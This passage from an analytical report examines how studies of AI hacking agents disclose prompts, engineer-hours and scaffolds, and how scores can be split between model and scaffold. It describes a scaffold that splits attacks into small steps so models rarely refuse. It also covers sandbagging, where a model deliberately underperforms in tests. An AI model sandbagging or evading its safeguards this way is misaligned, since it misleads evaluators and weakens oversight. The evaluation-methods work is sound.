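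The 5.6% for tool use probably makes reporting look worse than it is. Researchers who gave a model no tools may not have thought to mention it, and a reader can often guess. Studies of hacking agents are less likely to omit tools entirely, because tools are so central to them. The figure for prompting strategy uses a looser standard, since a paper counts as disclosing its strategy if it describes the approach, even if it doesn't print the prompt. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a separate audit of 159 medical papers in leading journals, which found that only 49.1% gave the exact prompt.

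The audit covers medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning, but not security, so its rates may not hold for offensive studies. The papers with readable full text are also not a random selection, since about half are medical, compared with 28% of the others. The audit has no category for engineer-hours or tuning iterations, so a paper could disclose every setting the audit checks without reporting how long the prompt took to write.

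Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, examined the field that *Frontier Lag* leaves out. Their sample of fewer than 20 papers is too small for precise disclosure rates, but it allowed a closer look at test environments, metrics and methods of analysis. They recommend that researchers create baselines, build on existing test environments and add qualitative analysis to comprehensive metrics. The TermiAgent results support adding qualitative analysis, because PentestGPT's score of zero could be mistaken for a lack of ability by anyone who hasn't seen the placeholder in the logs.

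### Fang and colleagues' missing prompt

An early study of hacking agents shows that partial disclosure can tell readers little. In *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities*, Fang, Bindu and colleagues (2024) gave an agent descriptions of 15 publicly known software flaws. The agent exploited 87% of them with GPT-4 and none with any other model tested. They reported that the agent took only 91 lines of code and used a 1,056-token prompt. They withheld the prompt for ethical reasons and because OpenAI had asked them to, but offered it to researchers on request.

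A prompt of about 800 words is too short to contain a long hacking manual, which suggests that the agent relied heavily on the model's own knowledge. The small amount of code also suggests that an attacker would not need a large software project.

But a 1,056-token prompt could still contain help for particular tasks. A 50-token hint for each of the 15 flaws would use 750 tokens and leave 306 for general instructions. Nothing suggests that Fang and colleagues wrote such hints, but the length alone doesn't rule them out. It also doesn't show how many versions they tried, or whether they tuned the prompt for GPT-4 and then reused it for the other models. If they reused a prompt tuned for GPT-4, the gap between its 87% and the other models' zero would partly reflect the tuning.

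They could have answered these questions without publishing the prompt. They needed only one sentence to give the number of versions and the models used in tuning, and another to say whether the prompt mentioned any of the test flaws.

### Misuse, secrecy and space

The misuse argument is strong for a tool like TermiAgent. Mai and colleagues report that it succeeded on 137 of the 230 targets with a 4-billion-parameter model, which runs on consumer hardware. Built-in safeguards offered little protection, as GPT-5 refused 11 times in 1,150 tests and the other models never refused in the same number of tests each. The team attributes the low refusal rate partly to the scaffold, which divides an attack into small steps so that no single step reveals the whole risk. Anyone who downloaded the agent would therefore get much of its capability with no further engineering.

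The three teams nevertheless chose different policies. Mai and colleagues published their benchmark but withheld the agent and its attack programs. They plan to share a prototype and a limited set of those programs with researchers who prove their qualifications and sign a responsible-use agreement. Ji and colleagues give access to CTFAgent only to reviewed applicants from research institutions. Li and colleagues say their source code is available on GitHub.

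One objection to withholding is that attackers can already find most of the components. TermiAgent uses public attack programs for known flaws, which a sufficiently skilled attacker could assemble independently. Publication would still save that attacker work, because the team turned 1,378 of these programs into standard packages with instructions for the agent. The danger publication adds therefore depends partly on the labour it saves, which can be measured in engineer-hours. Withholding an agent that took two days to build delays a capable attacker very little, but the case for withholding it is much stronger if it took specialists six months. A team that records its hours can use them as evidence for its decision.

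Companies have a commercial reason to keep prompts secret, because a competitor could copy a good prompt in seconds even if it took months to develop. Openness among AI developers also appears to be falling. Gringras and Salahshoor cite the 2026 AI Index, which reports that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 to 40 over its last two editions.

Commercial secrecy justifies withholding less than companies might like. A competitor who reads that a system took 300 engineer-hours learns roughly how much the work cost, but not how to do it. If the exact total is sensitive, the company can give a range. Ablation scores may be more revealing, because they show which component is worth copying. A company could use general labels such as "memory" and "planning", so that readers can see how much the score depends on the scaffold without learning how either component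 works. If these labels would still help a competitor, the company could publish only the scores of a plain agent and the full system.

Lack of space is the weakest reason for not reporting human effort. TermiAgent's 700 lines of prompts would take up many pages of a conference paper, but hours and iteration counts fit in a sentence. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist with three core items: the exact model version, the kind of capability the paper makes claims about, and whether the model used its reasoning mode. Reporting all three would add about 500 characters to a typical methods section. Mai and colleagues included a table of tests on 12 parts of their format for describing attack programs, so they also had room for a line about human effort.

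### Publishing the record without the prompt

A team with a sensitive prompt can still publish most of the record:

| Record | What to publish | What to withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer-hours | Total for each skill | Detailed notes on attack techniques |
| Tuning iterations | Number, dates and scores | Exact changes to attack instructions |
| Prompts | Length, number of versions, any task-specific help and a hash of each version | The text |
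| Tuning tasks | Number of tasks and which were held out | Solutions |
| Ablations | Scores and a general name for each component | Code |
| Runs | Attempts and successes for each task | Transcripts with working attacks |

A hash is a short string that software calculates from a file. Changing one character in the file produces a different string, and nobody can recover a long prompt from its hash. If a team publishes a prompt's hash with its paper, an inspector can later confirm that the prompt the team provides is the one it hashed. Gringras and Salahshoor list hashes for two of the prompts in their study. A hash doesn't prove that the team used the prompt in the reported runs, so the run logs need to record the hash too.

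A count of successful attempts would have shown how reliable TermiAgent is on a single try, and the date of CTFAgent's last prompt version would have shown whether tuning continued after the 2024 competition. An attacker would not learn how to break into anything from either detail.

Some useful details are harder to separate from the attack. A tuning log might record that a score rose after the team added instructions for a particular type of database. That entry helps a reader classify the gain as security knowledge, but it also shows an attacker where extra instructions help. The team can publish the entry as "security knowledge, one vulnerability class" and disclose the name of the class only to an inspector.

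### What an inspector could attest

Offensive studies could adopt STREAM's arrangement for sensitive details, with a government institute or an outside security researcher as the inspector. The inspector would read the final prompt and earlier versions, look for help aimed at test tasks, compare the tuning log with the run logs, and rerun the agent on a few new tasks. For the invented study from the first section, the published statement might read:

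> I read all nine prompt versions and found no instructions specific to the 40 held-out tasks. The tuning log matches the dates of the code versions and the 243 recorded runs. I ran the final agent on ten new tasks, and it solved four. I could not verify the engineer-hours.

The rerun is only a rough check. With ten tasks, a 40% solve rate has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, so it is compatible with the published 52.5% and also with a much lower rate. But if the agent solved none of the new tasks, that would raise serious doubts about the original score.

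Offering access on request is weaker than attestation, because a team can make the offer without anyone having inspected the material. The team also decides who qualifies, and its members may move on or stop replying. Gringras and Salahshoor's audit of disclosure has the same problem, because the log of how they resolved disagreements between their two human coders is available only on request, although they had planned to deposit it.

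Attestation also requires readers to trust the inspector. An inspector may hesitate to publish an unwelcome finding if the developer pays them or controls their future access to models. The statement needs to name the inspector, disclose any payment and list what the team refused to show. Readers can then judge the inspector's independence, but they still can't examine the prompt or decide whether they would classify its contents the same way.

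Neither readers nor inspectors can fully check the reported hours. Dated code versions can reveal an impossible claim, such as three hours of work spread over 40 versions and two months, but they can't show whether the work took 60 hours or 90.

Discarded work is also difficult to check, since a team could delete its failed prompts before the inspector arrives. Bills from the model's provider can help because they show how many tokens the team used during the project. If the tuning log accounts for 430 million tokens and the bills show two billion, the inspector can ask about the rest. A team that runs an open model on its own computers receives no such bills, so the inspector may have only the team's word that the log is complete.

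## What can a reader conclude about the model from a full record?

A full record lets a reader judge how much help a model had in reaching its score and estimate how it would do with less. It doesn't let the reader divide credit for the score between the model and the researchers, and it can't show that another team couldn't get a higher score from the same model.

### Two models that both score 62%

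Suppose two models, A and B, each solve 31 of the same 50 held-out tasks. A solved 20 as a plain agent, before its team spent 120 engineer-hours and 35 tuning iterations on it. B solved 29 as a plain agent, and its team spent 4 hours on it.

B needs less help than A to reach this score. Someone who downloads a public plain agent and does no further work on it can expect to solve about 29 tasks with B and 20 with A. Engineer-hours are a rough measure, but timesheet errors are unlikely to explain a thirtyfold difference. A's team may still have reached 60% in the first week and gained almost nothing afterwards, which dated versions of its agent would show. The plain-agent scores don't depend on how the teams spent their hours, but they are noisy. If each agent made one run and the results are independent, the 95% interval for B's 18-point lead is −1 to 37 points.

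The two models might not be equal after equal effort. B's team stopped after 4 hours, so nobody knows what B would score after 120 hours. B might be unable to solve any of the 19 tasks it failed, or it might reach 80%.

Published results are mixed, so B's strong start doesn't settle the question. In Starace's comparison on GAIA, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from structured scaffolds on the harder questions. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually reached higher scores at large token budgets but gained less than older models when the same budget was split across several attempts.

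Running B in the scaffold that A's team built is the quickest way to learn more. If B solves 38 tasks there, much of that team's work helps B too. If B stays at 31, it might still gain from 120 hours of tuning aimed at its own failures.

### Dividing a score between model and researchers

To estimate the researchers' share of a score, a team needs at least two models and two scaffolds. Suppose that researchers tune a scaffold and run a weak and a strong model both in it and as plain agents:

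| Model | Plain agent | Tuned scaffold | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 10% | 12% | 2 |
| Strong | 40% | 62% | 22 |

Of the strong model's 22-point gain, 20 points appear only when it is combined with the tuned scaffold. This is an interaction like the one between two scaffold components (62 − 40 − 12 + 10 = 20).

The best combination scores 52 points more than the worst. How many of those points the model receives depends on the order in which someone makes the two improvements:

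| Rule | Points for the model | Points for the scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the scaffold first, then the model | 50 | 2 |
| Improve the model first, then the scaffold | 30 | 22 |
| Average the two orders | 40 | 12 |

Every row adds up to 52, and the scores give no reason to prefer one row to another. Dividing the 20 joint points requires choosing a rule, and that choice determines the result.

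Geneticists met the same problem when they tried to measure how much genes and environment each contribute to human traits. Lewontin (1974) illustrated it with two workmen in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes*. If both men lay bricks, we can measure each man's contribution by counting his bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't tell who contributed more by comparing the volumes of mortar and bricks. A model and its scaffold are usually like the second pair, since neither solves a hacking task alone.

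The standard way around this is to divide the variation between scores instead of the score itself. *MedicalHarness* (2026), an evaluation of models and harnesses on medical tasks, does this by splitting each score into an overall mean, a model effect, a harness effect and an interaction, plus variation between repeated runs. For the strong model in the tuned scaffold, without repeated runs, the split is

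62 = 31 + 20 + 6 + 5

The overall mean is 31. The strong model's average is 20 points above it, and the tuned scaffold's average is 6 points above it. The strong model with the tuned scaffold scores 5 points more than these figures add up to, and that difference is the interaction. The interaction was given as 20 earlier, but it is 5 here because this method spreads it over all four cells. Squaring 20, 6 and 5 and dividing each square by their total gives the shares of the variation: 87% for the model, 8% for the scaffold and 5% for the interaction.

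*MedicalHarness* reports the interaction between model and scaffold separately, but also includes it in the scaffold's "harness share", which is 13%. Counting the interaction as part of the model's share instead would reduce the scaffold's share to 8%. Either number could mislead a reader, because the strong model loses more than a third of its score without the tuned scaffold.

The shares also depend on which models are compared. If the weak model were replaced with one that scores 38% as a plain agent and 60% in the tuned scaffold, the strong model would still score 40% and 62%, but the scaffold's share of the variation would be 99% because the two models barely differ. Lewontin made the same objection to heritability estimates, which describe one population in one range of environments and don't show what would happen if either changed.

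### How large are joint effects in practice?

These difficulties matter because the joint effects of model and scaffold are not always small. Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite results from HAL, an agent leaderboard, in which changing the scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 68% to 34% and GPT-5 from 46% to 12%. Both lost 34 points, so the sum of a model effect and a scaffold effect fits their scores exactly. A third model, o4-mini, lost nearly 48 points, so no such sum fits all three.

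Even for the first two models, the result depends on the unit of measurement. Measured in odds (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), the better scaffold helped GPT-5 more, multiplying its odds by about 6.2, compared with about 4.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* provides evidence against large effects specific to particular pairings of model and scaffold. In its analysis across benchmarks, these effects made up a small share of the variation in results, whichever benchmark and scaffold the researchers left out. But task difficulty, differences between benchmarks and unexplained variation made up about 82% of the total, leaving 18% for everything else, including the models themselves, so a pairing effect could be a small share of the total and still matter in a comparison between two models. Starace tested directly whether scaffolds helped all five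 models equally on GAIA, and rejected that hypothesis (*p* < 0.0001) in each of three versions of the analysis.

As with scaffold components, small experiments can't measure a joint effect precisely. On a customer-service benchmark, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues found that one scaffold tripled the gap between two Claude models. But they ran each of the 15 tasks only once, and the gap was one task under the standard scaffold and about three under the other. If each of the four scores behind the invented 20 points came from one run on 50 tasks, the 95% interval would be about 20 ± 23 points.

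*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) describes a test framework that runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, so that readers can take each contribution directly from the results. This design shows what each scaffold adds to each model, which is more than most studies report. If those additions differ from model to model, however, the results don't give a single share for the model. Even with all four combinations run, the invented table could also understate what a scaffold can add to the weak model. If the researchers tuned the scaffold on the strong model's failures, the weak model might have gained more than 2 points from a scaffold tuned on its own failures.

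### Capability as a function of effort

Instead of dividing the score, a team can test dated versions of its agent, as described earlier, and report how the score changes with effort. Let *C*<sub>M</sub>(*e*) be the held-out solve rate of model *M* after *e* engineer-hours, using the version that did best on the development tasks. The curve starts at the plain agent's score, *C*<sub>M</sub>(0), and ends where the team stopped. For the first two invented models, it might look like this:

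| Engineer-hours | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 58% |
| 4 | 46% | 62% |
| 30 | 58% | not tested |
| 120 | 62% | not tested |

Readers can use the table to compare the models at equal effort up to 4 hours, where B leads by 16 points. The empty cells show that nobody has compared them beyond that. Someone who sees only the two final scores would probably miss this.

Lewontin recommended the same kind of table for genetics, called the norm of reaction, which gives the trait that results from each combination of genotype and environment. In some of his diagrams, the curves of two genotypes cross, so each does better than the other in some environments. The curves of two models could also cross, with one model ahead after an afternoon of elicitation and the other ahead after three months.

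Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticised Lewontin's examples for not separating effects from measurable factors. The distinction matters for agents too. "Tuned scaffold" is the name of a condition, and 22 points is its effect on one model, but engineer-hours are a factor that another team can measure and vary.

Both ends of the curve are useful for judging a threat. McFadyen and colleagues argue that, for computing, the low end shows what people with few resources could do and the high end shows what well-resourced attackers could do. For A, 40% is a better guide to the first group and 62% to the second.

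A curve of performance against engineering hours also needs a fixed token budget. If a team raised the budget halfway through tuning, readers would attribute any gain from the extra tokens to the engineers' work.

The number of permitted attempts also needs to stay fixed. Wei and colleagues trained a model on its own successful runs for five or ten passes through the data. On the development tasks, the model trained for ten passes did better on a single attempt, but its solutions were less varied, so it gained less from repeated attempts. The best version for a target that allows one attempt may therefore not be the best for a target that allows many.

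### Three claims and the evidence for each

People draw at least three different conclusions from a high score, and each needs different evidence:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What the records of A and B support |
|---|---|---|
| This model acts with little human help | Plain-agent score, few engineer-hours, no hints for particular tasks or during runs | B on 29 tasks, A on 20 |
| This system can do the task | A verified success by the reported agent, and repeated runs if the claim is about reliability | Both, on the 31 tasks each solved |
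| No one could elicit more | Assumptions about other teams, future methods and the model's own behaviour | Neither |

The first claim always depends on a scaffold, because someone had to write even the plain agent's loop and install its tools. If that software is public, a plain-agent score is still reasonable evidence of what the model does with little help.

The second claim doesn't depend on how many hours went into tuning. If an agent breaks into a test machine after 1,000 hours of tuning, the system can do it, provided the transcript shows a real attack and not a leaked answer or a scoring error. A's improvement from 20 to 31 tasks supports this claim about A and its scaffold, but not the claim that A needs little help.

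One genuine success proves that the system can do a task, but a failure only shows that this version of the agent didn't do it on those attempts.

### Why an effort log cannot set an upper limit

The claim that no one could elicit more covers every scaffold that nobody has built yet. A log of failed improvements is weaker evidence for it than it may seem. Suppose that A's team makes ten more changes after reaching 62% and none of them helps. If each change had the same independent chance *p* of raising the score, the probability of ten failures is

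(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup>

If each change independently has probability *p* of helping, the chance that ten changes all fail is (1 − *p*)^10, which stays above 5% for any *p* up to about 26%. Ten failures are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a 26% chance that the next change will work. At that rate, another ten changes would have a 95% chance of including at least one that helps. The calculation assumes that future changes resemble the ones already tried, but a team with different skills may try something the original team never considered.

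Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators increase the number of attempts and the length of runs until the score stops rising, and show that it has stopped. This is a sensible minimum, but a score that has stopped rising under one method can still rise under another. In their study, for example, rewriting the prompt did better than repeating attempts unchanged.

McFadyen and colleagues found a larger example on HealthBench, where extra tokens for a single attempt had barely helped. When they divided the full budget among ten separate attempts, average performance rose from 0.50 to 0.78. The 0.78 score counts a success if any of the ten attempts succeeds, so someone would still have to recognise the right answer. In hacking, a captured flag or a working login usually shows which attempt succeeded.

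A success rate that stays flat as the token budget grows can also rise suddenly. AISI's simulated network attack, *The Last Ones*, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. A team that raised the budget from 1 million to 20 million tokens would have seen no completed attacks and might have concluded that more tokens would not help.

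*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports that performance levelled off beyond a certain number of tokens for models from every release period it examined. Plateaus are therefore common, at least with the methods used to produce those data. McFadyen and colleagues warn that time limits, caps on the number of turns and poor handling of long histories can each cause a plateau.

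Small test sets make plateaus hard to identify. McFadyen and colleagues estimate how fast a score *y* is still rising at the largest budget from the gain over the last doubling:

*g* = [*y*(budget) − *y*(budget/2)] / log<sub>10</sub> 2

They treat growth as weak if *g* is below 1 percentage point per tenfold increase. The same formula works for engineer-hours. If A solved one more of the 50 tasks after 120 hours than after 60, the gain would be 2 percentage points and *g* would be 6.6. With one run per task, the smallest possible gain is one task, so the test can't distinguish a flat curve from a slowly rising one.

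#### Assumptions about other people

To argue that attackers couldn't get more out of a model, an evaluator has to show that the test team had at least as much skill, time, computing power and access to the model as those attackers. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, commits the company to extrapolating from the resources it used for elicitation to those available to the attackers it is concerned about. An effort log records only the test team's resources, such as the 120 hours A's team spent. Evidence of the attackers' resources has to come from other sources, such as intelligence on criminal groups.

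Even a good comparison goes out of date as scaffolds improve. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can repeat the test with better scaffolds and restrict access if the result is worrying. Nobody can recall published model weights, so an upper limit on an open model's capabilities would have to cover everything that anyone might later build around it, which one team's tests can't do.

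#### Assumptions about the model

A model may also perform below its ability in a test. It may refuse the task, or copy how a person would do it when another approach would suit the model better. More worryingly, it may sandbag, which means deliberately performing badly to appear less capable. If it sandbags on every prompt the team tries, more hours of prompt writing may not improve its results, and the log will look like a record of thorough work on a weak model.

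Evaluators can respond by fine-tuning the model on similar tasks, so that training penalises poor performance. For the result to serve as an upper limit, several things have to be true:

- The model also underperforms on the training tasks. If it holds back only on the most sensitive test tasks, training has nothing to correct.
- The training signal can recognise poor performance. Human demonstrations may fall short of what the model could do by its own methods.
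- Training actually removes the behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model that never tries its best strategy never receives a reward for it.

The tests on password-locked models address part of this, but they can't show that a procedure would recover an ability that nobody knew about or one hidden in a different way.

A's team could more easily defend the narrower claim that two specialists with 120 hours, a stated token budget and the tools available in October 2026 reached 62%. The team could also report how much the last 60 hours added. A developer can then add a safety margin for stronger attackers and later methods, although its size remains a judgement.

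### When only the whole system matters

The earlier objection that only the model and scaffold together matter is right for some decisions. A company buying an agent to test its own network needs to know what the product finds, how reliably and at what price. A defender facing a particular attack tool needs to know what that tool can do. For both, A and B in their final scaffolds are equally capable as far as the test shows, and the 120 hours don't affect the decision because someone else has already spent them.

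The objection fails when the scaffold can change. A developer that releases a model doesn't choose the systems others build with it, so it needs to consider a range of them. On the day of release, anyone with a plain agent could expect about 58% from B, but only people who could obtain A's tuned scaffold or do similar tuning themselves could expect 62% from A. If A's team published its scaffold, that difference in access would largely disappear.

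The same applies to a company that replaces the model inside an existing agent. In the invented table, the tuned scaffold adds 22 points to one model's score and 2 to the other's, so the old system's score is a poor predictor of the new system's.

Legal responsibility may also depend on the difference. Wei and colleagues note that US liability law may require developers to consider foreseeable modifications to their models. If an attacker used B after 4 hours of routine work, its developer would struggle to argue that the modification was unforeseeable. With A, a court might also want to know what the 120 hours added, and whether the people who did the work supplied the attack knowledge themselves.
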